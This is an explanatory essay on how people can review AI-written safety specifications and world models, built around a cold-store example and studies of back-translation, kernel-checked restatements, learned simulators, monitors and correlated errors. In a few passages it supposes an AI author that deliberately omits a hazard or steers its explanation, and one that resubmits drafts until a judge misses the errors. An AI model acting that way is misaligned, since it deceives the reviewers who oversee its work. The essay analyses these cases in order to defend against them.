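In late November 2025, Harmonic's AI prover Aristotle proved a Lean statement of problem 124 on a website that collects questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Nguyễn, Buzzard and Xue (2025) discussed the news on 30 November in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread on a forum for Lean users. Buzzard wanted somebody who knew the Erdős problems to confirm the statement "before everyone goes crazy".

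Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, replied in the same thread a few hours later that the proof was correct and settled a question Erdős had asked in two problem collections in 1997. But Erdős had posed two versions of the problem, and the AI had solved the easier one. The harder version came from a 1996 paper with three co-authors, and the new proof did not appear to resolve it. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have had the harder version in mind in 1997 but misstated it. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, so the problem followed from a known result, and that nobody had noticed this until the AI found its proof.

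The Lean translation also added an unintended hypothesis, but *Formal Conjectures* reports that the proof didn't rely on it. A reviewer who compared the Lean text with the 1997 wording could have removed the extra hypothesis and still approved the easier problem. Bloom could tell the versions apart because he knew the 1996 paper.

Another clue was that the proof was very short. Buzzard remarked on this the first morning, and said that most interesting problems are unlikely to have such short solutions. An accreditor can use the same clue. The AI author's proof of the door-alarm clause relies only on the fact that the door never opens in the model, and a reviewer who asked why the proof never mentions the alarm would soon find the fault.

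### Plain-language versions and sample behaviour

Back-translation can help reviewers. An AI system turns the formal text into ordinary language, and somebody compares the result with the original request. Developers often automate the comparison too. Ospanov and colleagues checked one such automated judge against people who read the Lean statements themselves. For translations by the AI system Herald, the judge passed 97.5% of the problems in miniF2F's test set, while the human reviewers passed 62.7%. For a second system, Kimina, the judge passed 98.4% and the human reviewers passed 90.6%.

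Repeated attempts probably explain much of the difference, since those scores allowed 128 attempts at each problem. When each system had only one attempt, the AI judge passed 49.6% of Herald's translations and people passed 55.3%, so the AI judge was not especially lenient. With 128 attempts, a system could keep producing translations until the judge missed the errors in one. An accreditor should therefore be wary of an AI author that revises a draft until the back-translation looks right, just as with one that tries many random seeds and submits the best run.

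*Fyan* (2026) describes a stricter AI audit, which compares a formal statement with its source and allows only the differences on a fixed list. The developers rechecked 300 statements from an existing test set against one written criterion and relabelled 56 of them. The audit still missed 46 inconsistencies, each time because it classed a real difference as a permitted one. The relabelling matters more to an accreditor, because whether a formal text is faithful depends partly on how much rewording the reviewers allow. Reviewers should settle that before they start.

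Reviewers can also judge behaviour instead of formulas. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), a user labels sample runs as acceptable or not and, when able, answers questions in ordinary language. The program can start with millions of candidate formulas, and it discards every one that disagrees with a label. The approach resembles TiCoder's, but the candidates are formulas rather than programs.

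*Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) measured how well people can convey a formal specification without writing one. Participants taught a robot to set a table. On one task, the program ranked the intended formula as most likely for 14 of 21 participants. For four others, its top-ranked formula differed from the intended one by a single clause. This is a good result for people who wrote no formulas, and a physical robot set the table correctly in every test run. In a specification for a cold store, however, an error of one clause could leave out the requirement about the door.

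Both teams behind the reading studies also made suggestions that they did not test. Siu and colleagues recommend asking reviewers to choose between several specifications, because people who must choose are less inclined to approve whatever they are shown. They also recommend showing example runs beside the formula. Greenman and colleagues suspect that participants would have avoided one common error if the question had asked for one sequence of events that satisfies the formula and one that breaks it.

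ARIA has called for review tools with similar aims. A useful test of such a tool would compare how many missing hazards reviewers find with and without it.

### Restatements that a kernel checks

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a review aid that relies less on the AI author's honesty. Hickey, a formal-methods specialist, spent five weeks in July and August directing a small group of Claude agents that proved theorems, built a verified compiler and designed a chip. With each specification and proof, the agents had to supply a restatement of the specification in simpler vocabulary and a proof that the specification implies the restatement. The kernel also checks this second proof. The restatement can therefore omit some of what the agents proved but cannot add to it.

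Suppose the model of the cold store has a door that can open, and the AI has proved that the temperature stays at or below 8 °C *if nobody opens it*. The kernel rejects the restatement "the temperature stays at or below 8 °C" because it doesn't follow from what was proved. The sentence the pharmacist reads must therefore include the condition, and she would immediately object to that condition.

If the model of the cold store has no door, the kernel accepts the short restatement because it is true in the model. The method exposes only the conditions stated in the theorem, not those the author has built into the definitions. Hickey partly addresses this by requiring the author to name every unproved hypothesis in each statement and say whether a later proof will remove it or whether it belongs to another discipline, such as semiconductor physics. Under that rule, the cold-store theorem should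 include the hypothesis that heat enters only through the walls, which an engineer could reject. But the AI author would first have to recognise this as an assumption.

Hickey also has a procedure for finding errors in the request. He writes the objective in prose, has it critiqued for inconsistencies and gaps, and then answers questions in a recorded interview before any formal work begins. For a pharmacy, someone might first mention deliveries during that interview.

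Hickey's evidence comes from one project. The kernel guarantees that a restatement is no stronger than the theorem, but his evidence that restatements make a specification easy to understand is his own daily use of them. He has decades of experience with formal reasoning, so a pharmacist might find them much harder to understand.

### When the AI author also writes the explanation

An AI author that overlooked the door could write a clear account of how the store stays cold, and every sentence might describe the model accurately. The pharmacist would read about insulation, thermometer readings and cooling rates, and nothing would remind her of deliveries. A misaligned author that left the door out on purpose could also choose which parts to explain at length and which to pass over.

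Participants in the capture-the-flag study liked the English versions but did not read them any more accurately, and they leaned towards approval. If AI-written explanations have the same effect, they could make reviewers more confident without making them better at finding errors, even when the author is honest. This is an inference, since the study's English text was a plain rendering of the formula, not written to persuade.

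An easy precaution is to ask reviewers to list hazards themselves before they see the model or its explanation. Most pharmacy staff would name the door within a minute if asked what could warm up a cold store. Reviewers can then look for each item on their list in the model. The list will be incomplete, but the AI author won't have influenced what it leaves out.

The accreditor can also use a fixed program to translate the formal text into English. The translation would be duller than an AI system's prose and sometimes harder to follow, but the program would translate every clause by the same rules and could not skip an inconvenient one.

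Somebody can measure how much the review catches by planting known errors in the text. If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate of *d* is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 81%. Reviewers who know the text contains errors may also be slower to approve it. The estimate will probably be too high for missing hazards, because whoever planted the errors had to think of them first.

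### How much a team could read

The cold store model fits on a page, but an AI author might write a model of a whole region's medicine supply. Suppose that model has 100,000 lines, in 2,000 parts of 50 lines each, and that a domain expert and a formal-language expert read it together at 100 lines an hour, five hours a day. These numbers are invented, but the fourth row of the table uses a ratio from Hickey's project, where the agents wrote 1,884 lines of restatements for about 20,300 lines of compiler, system software and chip tooling, or roughly 9%.

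| What the two experts read | Lines | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 100,000 | 200 |
| A random sample of 300 parts | 15,000 | 30 |
| The 200 parts that could do the most harm | 10,000 | 20 |
| Restatements, at Hickey's ratio | 9,300 | 19 |
| The changes, if a new version alters 5% of the lines | 5,000 | 10 |

A full reading takes most of a working year, and an AI author could produce a new version overnight. Over 4.9 days near the end of his project, Hickey's agents added 56,951 lines of Lean while he was engaged for about 37 hours. At the reading rate assumed here, the two experts would need 114 days for those lines. Hickey read none of the proofs, which was reasonable because Lean's kernel checked them, but if the same lines had been assumptions about the physical world, nobody would have checked most of them.

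Experts can estimate how common errors are by reading a random sample. If they read 300 randomly chosen parts of a 2,000-part model and find no error, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the parts, or 20 in total, contain one. This assumes that they notice every error they read. If they notice only half, the limit rises to about 40 parts. Sampling is a poor way to find a single dangerous part, because a sample of this size has only a 15% chance of including it. No sample can include a hazard that the model leaves out.

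Reviewers can make better use of the same days by reviewing according to risk. If the theorem names its assumptions, a program can list those that the proof uses, and reviewers can leave the rest until later. They can then ask how wrong each assumption could be before the guarantee fails. In the cold store, the leak through the walls could double from 0.05 to 0.10 °C a minute and the temperature would still never pass 6.10 °C. Above 0.10 °C a minute, the leak exceeds what the cooling removes and the proof fails. The engineer can therefore work with a rough figure for the leak and ask whether anything could warm the store by more than 0.10 °C a minute. She would think of the door much sooner that way than by reading the formulas. However, somebody has to rank the risks, and if the AI author does it, the list will omit any hazard it has overlooked.

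Large teams would also divide the model into modules, so that a pharmacist reads about medicines and an engineer about cooling. Each part would then be read by someone who understands it, but errors between modules would be easier to miss. *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (2026) gives some evidence of this from lending. Reviewers reported a real problem in 9 of 23 judgements when a document contradicted itself, but in only 5 of 78 when it contradicted only another document. Loan files differ from world models, though, and the two groups of documents may have differed in other ways too.

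Somebody therefore has to review the connections separately. Twenty modules make 190 pairs, and most of those pairs will have no connection in the model. The unconnected pairs need review too, because a connection may be missing by mistake. For example, a regional model might have one correct module for doors and another for temperature, but nothing to carry heat from the first to the second, and that pair would look like every other unconnected pair.

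## How can an AI-built world model be shown to match the world?

Measurements can reveal a fault that no reviewer has thought of. A temperature log from the cold store during a delivery will show the temperature rising faster than the AI author's model allows, even if no reviewer has mentioned a door. Assessors can therefore test a world model against data as well as read it. How much they learn from each method depends on the kind of model the AI system has built.

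### What an assessor can inspect

A neural simulator is a neural network that developers train on recordings to predict what happens next. For the cold store, it would take the latest temperatures and the state of the cooling, and output the next temperature. Dalrymple and colleagues put black-box simulators like this at level 1 of their world-model scale. An assessor can only run the network and compare its output with real readings, because there is no way to look up what it assumes.

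A language model can instead write the world model as a program, as the AI author did for the cold store. An assessor can find the code for a door, change a number and rerun the program, or give the program to a prover.

The third kind is a probability distribution over many models. Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning researcher and co-author of the position paper, wants to use one as the basis for a system he calls a Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes building it from two components. The world model generates causal theories and assigns each a probability based on the observations. The inference machine combines the theories to estimate the probability of any answer to a question.

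Suppose such a system assigns a 95% probability to the theory that the cold store is sealed and 5% to the theory that it has a door. If the door theory implies a 10% chance of spoiled medicines each day, the combined risk is at least 0.5% a day, five times what the specification permits. The system would reject the controller even though the more probable theory implies that the controller is safe.

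The system is only cautious in this way if at least one of its theories includes the door. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) assumes that the true model is among the theories the system can consider. If it isn't, the probabilities still add up to 1, and the system may become very confident in the least bad of several wrong theories. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the exact calculation is usually intractable, so a trained network would have to approximate the probabilities.

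| Kind of model | How to find out whether it has a door | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Neural simulator | Simulate delivery days and look for a jump in temperature | How it behaves on days unlike those tested |
| Program | Search the text | Whether the numbers are right and what else is missing |
| Distribution over theories | Read a sample of the theories and see how many include a door | Whether the probabilities are right and whether every theory omits the same thing |

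### How accurate are AI-written programs?

Small errors don't build up in programs as they do in networks, unless the program's rules are wrong. Language models can also act as neural simulators by predicting the next state directly. *From Word to World* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on SciWorld, a text-based science environment, rose from about 57% to 73% after it saw three examples. Open models reached 98% after training on records of that environment. But if each step is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, a 20-step run is entirely right only 67% of the time.

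*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on three small simulated worlds, including a queue of patients awaiting treatment. A language model received the rules in plain language and wrote a program, which the researchers accepted only if it ran without breaking certain declared conditions. The accepted programs were exactly right in all 24 runs of 20 steps, while a language model that predicted one step at a time completed none of the 24 correctly. In situations ten times larger than normal, the programs got every question right, while a small network trained on 10,000 transitions got none right.

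The comparison comes from a company that makes a framework for building such programs, and the worlds had simple rules that somebody had already written down. Schwoebel and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't establish that the rules are right. When a weak language model wrote the programs, the checks accepted all of them, although none was correct in every branch. They also say that when a program reproduces its rules exactly, the remaining error lies in the specification of those rules and in perception. The cold-store program has this problem because it correctly implements rules that leave out the store's door.

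Models do worse when part of the situation is hidden. The programs written by language models in *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025) were correct for every game where players can see everything. For gin rummy, where players hold hidden cards, the program predicted 79% of new transitions correctly, and its inferences about the hidden information were right only about 52% of the time. Chance also causes difficulty, and *CASSANDRA* (2026) notes that earlier methods for writing probabilistic programs had not been tested in complex random environments. A real cold store has both problems, because deliveries arrive unpredictably and a thermometer doesn't show whether ice is forming behind a panel.

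An AI author can also work out the rules for itself. In *Algebraic World Model* (2026), Claude Opus 5 built models of 25 public games, starting each without prior concepts and using a median of 10 rules per game. The researchers formalised the models in Lean and tested frozen rules on new play. On one game, the rules accepted between 99.47% and 99.95% of the valid transitions. This test is useful for a safety model because a sound over-approximation has to accept everything that really happens. It isn't sufficient, since a model that accepted every imaginable transition would also pass. Even at 99.95%, a model that processed one transition a minute, with independent errors, would have only about a 49% chance of getting through a day without one.

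### Learned simulators in driving and robotics

Researchers increasingly use neural simulators to judge whether a robot or a car behaves safely. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists several systems that test robot controllers inside generated video, including one from Google's Gemini Robotics team that uses a simulator based on the company's Veo video model. The survey describes agreement with results from real robots as the standard for simulated tests.

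In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) measured how well two driving simulators, Vista and Epona, follow a driver's commands. Both generate video of the road ahead in response to a planned path. The researchers used 400 clips of real driving, spread evenly over eight manoeuvres, and gave each simulator the command paired with each clip. A separate network then estimated which manoeuvre the generated video showed and where the car had gone.

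| Measure | Vista (2024) | Epona (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from real video (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Manoeuvre matched the command (chance is 12.5%) | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Ended within 3 m of the commanded position | 8% | 28% |
| Longest run with an average error of 1.8 m or less | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista's video looked more realistic, but Epona followed commands better, so an assessor who chose by appearance would pick the worse simulator for a safety test. The limit of 1.8 m is half the width of an American traffic lane. At 50 km/h a car covers about 22 m in 1.6 seconds, which is too short for judging most manoeuvres. The network that estimated the paths was off by an average of 0.77 m on real clips, so the distances are approximate.

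These figures overstate both simulators' value for safety testing, because the test measured only whether the car followed its instructions. Oefinger and colleagues did not check whether the simulated world reacted as the real one would, for example whether a pedestrian would step back. They explain that the training recordings mostly show ordinary human driving, so the simulator has little basis for predicting what follows an unusual action. *ReSim* (2025) points out that collecting a varied set of hazardous manoeuvres on real roads is infeasible. Training data are therefore scarcest for the situations that safety tests most need to simulate. Good scores on a standard benchmark may not help much either, since *Beyond Simulation* (2025) says it is unclear whether traffic simulators that achieve them are suitable even for training a driving system.

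### Are the guarantees only about the model?

Critics of guaranteed safe AI argue that no proof can show that a model matches the world. Andrew Dickson makes this argument in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, using the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, as one example. Engineers used formal verification to show that certain bugs would not make the lander's software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. According to an analysis Dickson cites, about 80% of the risk that a Mars mission fails comes from things other than software.

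Dickson expects the problem to be worse for the dangers that matter most. He argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life. He adds that even with a perfect simulator, nobody could measure a body's starting state in enough detail. A commenter on the essay objected that Dickson was attacking a stronger proposal than the published ones, which include narrower aims such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain known pathogens.

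Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes the same argument more briefly in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says the three-part design hasn't solved the problem and that "you've just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather people spent that time asking directly what could go wrong.

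Ammann's reply, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, relies on sound over-approximation, which means that the model allows a range of behaviour where the modellers are unsure, so it need not be exact. This also answers much of Dickson's point about starting conditions. The proof for the cold store assumes only that the temperature starts at or below 6 °C, and doesn't require the temperature of each box. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people in the same way. If the model allows a pharmacist to open the door at any moment, nobody has to predict when she will.

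Ammann also mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. Its developers couldn't easily model the soft rubber of the bat, so they approximated it with three extra springs. The robot could beat most human players. This shows that a simplified model can be useful, but it isn't an example of a sound one. Ammann notes that the approximation had no certified error bound, and a robot that sometimes misses the ball does no harm.

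### Widening the range for the cold store

Over-approximation works for the cold store as Ammann describes once somebody knows about the door. An open door adds 0.30 °C a minute, so an engineer might raise the model's upper limit on incoming heat from 0.05 to 0.30 °C a minute. The old proof then correctly fails, because the cooling removes only 0.10 °C a minute.

The proof holds again if a more powerful cooling unit removes 0.35 °C a minute. If a reading is just below 6 °C, the cooling stays off for a minute and the temperature rises to just under 6.30 °C. The cooling comes on at the next reading, and the temperature falls by at least 0.05 °C a minute until it is below 6 °C. The modelled temperature therefore never passes 6.30 °C, no matter how often or how long staff open the door.

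But the engineer has widened the range by too little. Heat still leaks through the walls while the door is open, so the true maximum is 0.35 °C a minute. In this case the mistake is harmless. The peak becomes 6.35 °C, and the new cooling can only just hold the temperature steady with the door open. It has no spare capacity, so if someone also brings in a pallet of warm stock, the temperature will keep rising for as long as the door stays open.

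Modellers can't solve this by making every range very wide. If the model allowed power cuts of any length, no controller could satisfy the specification, because without cooling, heat coming through the walls alone can warm the store from 6 °C to 8 °C in 40 minutes. The modellers would have to assume a maximum length for power cuts, perhaps because a backup generator starts within ten minutes. That assumption is another claim about the world, so somebody has to test the generator to check it.

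Ammann's reply is therefore a good answer to the objection that models are never exact, but not to Hatfield-Dodds's question about who shows that they match reality. Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They are right, and this helps an engineer who looks for the 0.05 °C figure and can see that it is too low. But an assumption the author never noticed does not appear in the model as a number to correct. Finding it takes the kind of questioning that Hatfield-Dodds recommends, and engineers can then use the model to work out how much cooling is enough. Dickson's criticism is strongest where that questioning has barely begun, as with the effects of an unfamiliar virus.

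### How much data would be enough?

A small probability of error per minute can become a large one over a day. Suppose the cold-store model is wrong with probability at most 0.0001 in any minute. By the formula (1 − ε)ⁿ from Dalrymple and colleagues, the guarantee then holds for all 1,440 minutes with probability at least 0.9999¹⁴⁴⁰, or about 0.87. This bound is below the 0.999 the pharmacy asked for.

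The calculation assumes that the probability of a new error stays at or below ε as long as the model has been right so far. Without that assumption, adding up the risk for each minute still gives at least 1 − 1,440 × 0.0001, or 0.856, so the result hardly depends on it. The formula also counts every wrong minute as a disaster and doesn't account for errors coming in groups. If the wrong minutes all came from ten-minute door openings, the same ε would mean one opening about every 69 days, and about 98.6% of days would be free of error. Finally, the formula requires a value for ε, which nobody can determine by inspecting the model.

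One way to avoid the formula is to count the days on which the real store stays at or below 8 °C. As with the AI author's test tasks, 95% confidence in a success rate of at least 0.999 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Each trial here lasts a full day, so the test can't be sped up and takes a little over eight years.

Counting minutes instead of days doesn't help. If the model were right in all 10,080 minutes of a week of readings, and the minutes were independent, the 95% limit on ε would be about 0.0003. That guarantees only about a 0.65 probability that the model is right for a whole day. To reach the ε of 0.0000007 that the pharmacy needs, the assessor would need about 4.3 million minutes without an error, which is again about 3,000 days.

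Both counts require the future to resemble the past. The days must be independent, the thermometer must register every failure, and the store, staff and controller must stay the same. An assessor could watch 30 similar stores for 100 days each, but a test that began in January would include no summer heat.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which an autonomous car drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. They write that its failure rate is then probably below one per million miles. Under the usual assumptions, the confidence in that limit is about 63%, and the limit at 95% confidence is three failures per million miles. They also warn that the inference may fail if other drivers become more aggressive around autonomous cars. Pharmacy staff might similarly start to prop the door open once they hear that the new cooling is strong enough to compensate.

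It is much easier to show with data that a model is wrong than that it is right. A single minute with a rise of 0.30 °C refutes the original range for the leak. An assessor should therefore collect data from the conditions most likely to contradict the model, such as the busiest delivery day in August, or cut the power on purpose and watch what happens. Engineers can also measure the insulation and calculate how much heat could get through it on the hottest day on record. That calculation relies on physics rather than on what happened to occur over eight years, but it covers only the heat sources the engineers included.

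### Controllers that seek out the model's errors

Past data can mislead even more once a controller has been optimised against the model. An optimiser tries many controllers and keeps whichever does best in the model. Some do well because they are good, and others because the model's errors favour them. A longer search has more chances to find controllers that benefit from these errors. This can happen without harmful intent from the optimiser or the AI that built the model.

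In the cold store, suppose that ice forms on the coils after 45 minutes of continuous cooling and reduces heat removal from 0.10 to 0.02 °C a minute. The model doesn't include ice. The original controller never runs the cooling that long, because the store needs at most 40 minutes to return to 6 °C, even after a delivery warms it to almost 8 °C. Eight years of its records would therefore contain no sign of the problem. An AI system then designs a controller that is cheaper to run, which chills the store to 3 °C every night while electricity costs less. This can take an hour, which is long enough for ice to form, and at the greatest leak the store then warms by 0.03 °C a minute with the cooling on.

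*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured this effect in neural world models. In one task, a simulated agent must go through a door to reach another room. A planning program tries 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 the world model rates best, generates more like them, and repeats. After each round, the researchers ran the plan in a separate simulator that stood in for the real world. The success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the world model predicted better and better results. At round 30, the planner failed on 52% of the problems it had solved earlier.

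The effect appeared in only some of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested. In seven, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, and in the other six it failed on at most 8%. Restricting the planner to the range of actions in the training data reduced these failures on some tasks but not on others, because a plan can combine actions within that range into a sequence that the model predicts badly.

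The world model's own predictions gave almost no warning that a plan would fail. On the task with the door, a plan's predicted score distinguished failed plans from successful ones about as well as chance. A small network trained to infer the actions between two successive predicted states provided a much more effective check. Penalising plans whose actions didn't match the inferred ones raised success after 30 rounds from 39% to 76%, though almost a quarter of the plans still failed.

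Other researchers have seen the same thing in training. *WoVR* (2026) describes robot controllers that practise inside a learned simulator. Errors build up over a long simulated run until the simulator shows a success that would not happen in reality, and training then steers the controller towards it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It calls a model exploitable if one controller does better than another in the model but worse in reality. When the range of possible controllers is large and continuous, essentially every model is exploitable unless its ranking of them exactly matches their real ranking. The result doesn't measure how much harm a wrong ranking would do. The paper also derives a limited planning horizon within which a weaker guarantee still holds.

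Programs have this weakness too. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studied a small board game with a tie-break rule that decided 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A program without the rule could correctly predict every move in a sample of random games. The chance that a sample of *N* random games never triggers the rule is 0.975ᴺ, or 60% for 20 games and 8% for 100. A game-playing program that planned with the incomplete model won 40.4% of 4,800 games, compared with 49.5% for one with the full rules. Showing the language model more examples did not make it add the missing rule. Claude Opus 5 worked out the rules of 25 games, which suggests that newer models that can explore for themselves may not have this limitation.

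Aguilar Martín also found an easy remedy. In another game, which he built by hand, a faulty part of a model passed 8,156 checks on 2,000 random games. Replacing one of those games with a game by a competent player exposed the fault. The equivalent for the cold store is to run the new controller for one night, with a spare thermometer and no medicines in the store. That trial would provide more information about the ice than all the old records.

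A proof over a sound over-approximation protects against exploitation, because the real store can't respond to any controller in a way the proof hasn't covered, though this holds only for quantities given a wide enough range. The cold-store model gives a range for the leak but a single figure for the cooling, so the kernel would accept a correct proof for a controller that ices up the coils.

### Monitoring the store in use

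If nobody can be sure of the model in advance, a monitor can keep checking it. Ammann suggests comparing each new observation with what the model allows and switching to a more conservative controller when they disagree. In one design she describes, an advanced controller does the normal work while a simple one stands by. The advanced controller may continue only while the simple one could still bring the system back to safety a step or two later, so nobody has to prove that the advanced controller will always be safe.

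The monitor for the original cold store would detect an open door quickly. Suppose the temperature is just below 6 °C, so the cooling is off when a driver opens the door. The next reading is almost 6.35 °C, while the model allows at most 6.05 °C. A simple controller can only turn on the cooling, which removes 0.10 °C a minute, too little to offset the open door. The store reaches 8 °C between six and seven minutes later unless somebody shuts the door, so the guarantee depends on whether anyone is near enough to hear an alarm. With the stronger cooling unit, the simple controller could manage without anyone's help.

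The fallback may not work in the situation that the model got wrong, which is when it is needed. When ice forms on the coils, the monitor detects that the temperature is rising although the cooling is on. Running the cooling continuously would keep the ice in place, even though it is the obvious safe response to a warm store. The cooling has to be turned off until the ice melts, and only someone who knew that ice could form would have programmed that. A power cut stops both the main controller and the fallback. Shutting the system down, as Ammann suggests for an AI system whose verification has not been renewed, would not be safe either, because the store would have no cooling.

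Sensitive monitors also raise false alarms. If thermometer noise pushes 1 reading in 1,000 over the limit, the alarm sounds more than once a day, and staff will soon ignore it. Requiring two high readings in a row would reduce these false alarms to about one every two years, assuming the errors are independent, but it uses up one of the six or seven minutes.

For more complicated systems, it can be hard even to decide which observations should raise an alarm. Oefinger and colleagues write that there is no reliable general method yet for detecting when a learned simulator is outside the conditions it was trained on. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, imagines a delivery robot that discovers a shortcut through a warehouse. Its world model predicts that the route is safe because it has very little data on the forklifts there. Delgrange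 wants the verifier to mark such a route as uncertified before the robot takes it. That would be better than a monitor's warning after the robot has met a forklift. His paper is a research agenda, and he notes that current estimates of a model's error often assume that the system has already explored everywhere.

Some warnings come too late however good the monitor is. If a DNA synthesiser produces a dangerous sequence because the world model wrongly classed it as harmless, the first observation that contradicts the model may be a sick patient. Likewise, by the time a monitor detects ice in the vaccine vials, the damage has already happened.

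Other errors never produce a warning. If the thermometer drifts until it reads 2 °C too low, the controller will hold the store at about 8 °C while every reading agrees with the model. A second thermometer would reveal the drift, unless somebody had calibrated both against the same faulty instrument.

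## Does agreement between independently trained models count as evidence?

If a second AI system agrees with the one that wrote a world model or safety specification, that is some evidence that the work is right. The evidence is weaker the more often the two systems make the same mistakes, and current language models have many mistakes in common.

An accreditor can ask the second system to write its own version of the world model or specification from the same brief, without seeing the first, and then compare the two. Or the accreditor can show it the first version and ask for criticism. Rewriting is probably better for finding omissions, because a system working from a description of the pharmacy may think of the door, even though a critic might overlook it when reading a version that doesn't mention one. Criticism takes less work, and each criticism concerns a particular point that a person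 can check.

### Comparing two versions

If two versions use the same variables, a solver can compare them, as with the two door-alarm clauses, by searching for a situation that either version allows and the other forbids. If no such situation exists, the versions are equivalent, even if they look different. If the solver finds one, a person can decide which version treats it correctly.

Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, built this comparison into VERIMED, a system that checks requirements for medical devices. A language model writes five formal versions of each requirement, and a solver compares every pair. In one example, the temperature of a dialysis fluid must stay between 33 and 40 °C. One version excluded both limits, another included both, and a third included only 40 °C. The solver identified the two limits as the temperatures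 on which the versions disagreed, and the language model rewrote the requirement to say whether each was allowed. Of 64 requirements for a dialysis machine, 12 produced versions that were not equivalent. After rewriting, each of the 12 produced only equivalent versions.

The disagreements were useful because they exposed ambiguous wording. The final agreement is much weaker evidence, since one language model wrote all the versions and the clarified text. It may have settled on a reading that the hospital did not want, so VERIMED shows the clarified requirement to the user. Every prompt also contained the same list of 85 variables. If such a list for the cold store left out the door, all the versions would omit it and still agree with each other.

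World models are harder to compare because two authors will usually choose different variables. One might use a single temperature for the whole store, while another uses one for each shelf. Somebody has to state how the variables correspond before a solver can compare the models, and a mistake in that correspondence could hide a real difference. Comparing the lists of variables is still useful, because it can show the accreditor, without a solver, that one model leaves out something the other includes, such as a door.

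An accreditor learns more from disagreement than from agreement. If two specifications differ, at most one is exactly what the pharmacy wants, so somebody made a mistake or the brief was ambiguous. World models are a partial exception, since two sound over-approximations can differ harmlessly, for example if one allows a leak of 0.05 °C a minute and the other 0.06. If two versions agree, they may both be right or both contain the same error.

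### Why separate authors miss the same hazards

Separately written programs do not fail independently, though engineers once hoped they would. In 1985 Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published a model that explains why. If failures were independent, two programs that each failed on 1 input in 1,000 would both fail on only 1 in a million.

Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a randomly chosen author gets case *x* wrong. One author gets a random case wrong with probability E[θ], the average of θ over all cases. Two authors who work separately both get it wrong with probability E[θ²], which equals E[θ]² + Var(θ). If their errors were independent, this probability would be only E[θ]². The variance is zero only if every case is equally hard, so any difference in difficulty makes joint errors more common than they would be if errors were independent.

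Suppose that every author finds the same 90% of the hazards in a cold store and has a 50% chance of missing each of the others. Each author then misses 5% of the hazards on average (0.10 × 0.5). Two authors both miss 2.5% (0.10 × 0.5²), which is ten times the 0.25% (0.05²) expected if their misses were independent. This can happen even if the authors never communicate and have nothing in common.

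| Authors | Hazards that all of them miss | Prediction under independence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 1.25% | 0.0125% |
| 5 | 0.31% | 0.00003% |

Each additional author still helps in this example, but only halves what remains. If there were also hazards that every author missed, adding more authors would not reveal them.

With the same numbers, two authors agree on 95% of the hazards, either both including them or both leaving them out. They have both missed 0.025 ÷ 0.95, or about 2.6%, of the hazards they agree on. That is roughly half of one author's error rate, but it would be about 0.3% if their errors were independent. Only one author has included each of the other 5% of hazards, so a comparison always reveals the omission.

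Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 and showed that authors who work in different ways can be less likely to fail together. If one author tends to miss hazards from deliveries and another tends to miss hazards from the power supply, they may almost never miss the same one. An accreditor would therefore prefer two authors with different weaknesses to two who only work separately.

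### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a direct test of independence. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, working separately, wrote 27 programs from the same requirements. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile, and had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already passed several million.

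Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own rate, two or more would have failed on the same test about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, and eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of limited precision. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees. Programs from different universities also failed on the same tests. One program from Irvine failed on all 323 tests that a program from Virginia failed.

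Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and ordinary testing may remove the faults found in only one program and leave the shared ones. The same could happen with AI-written specifications, since mechanical tests and expert review find the easier errors first. The remaining errors might then be the ones two AI authors are most likely to share.

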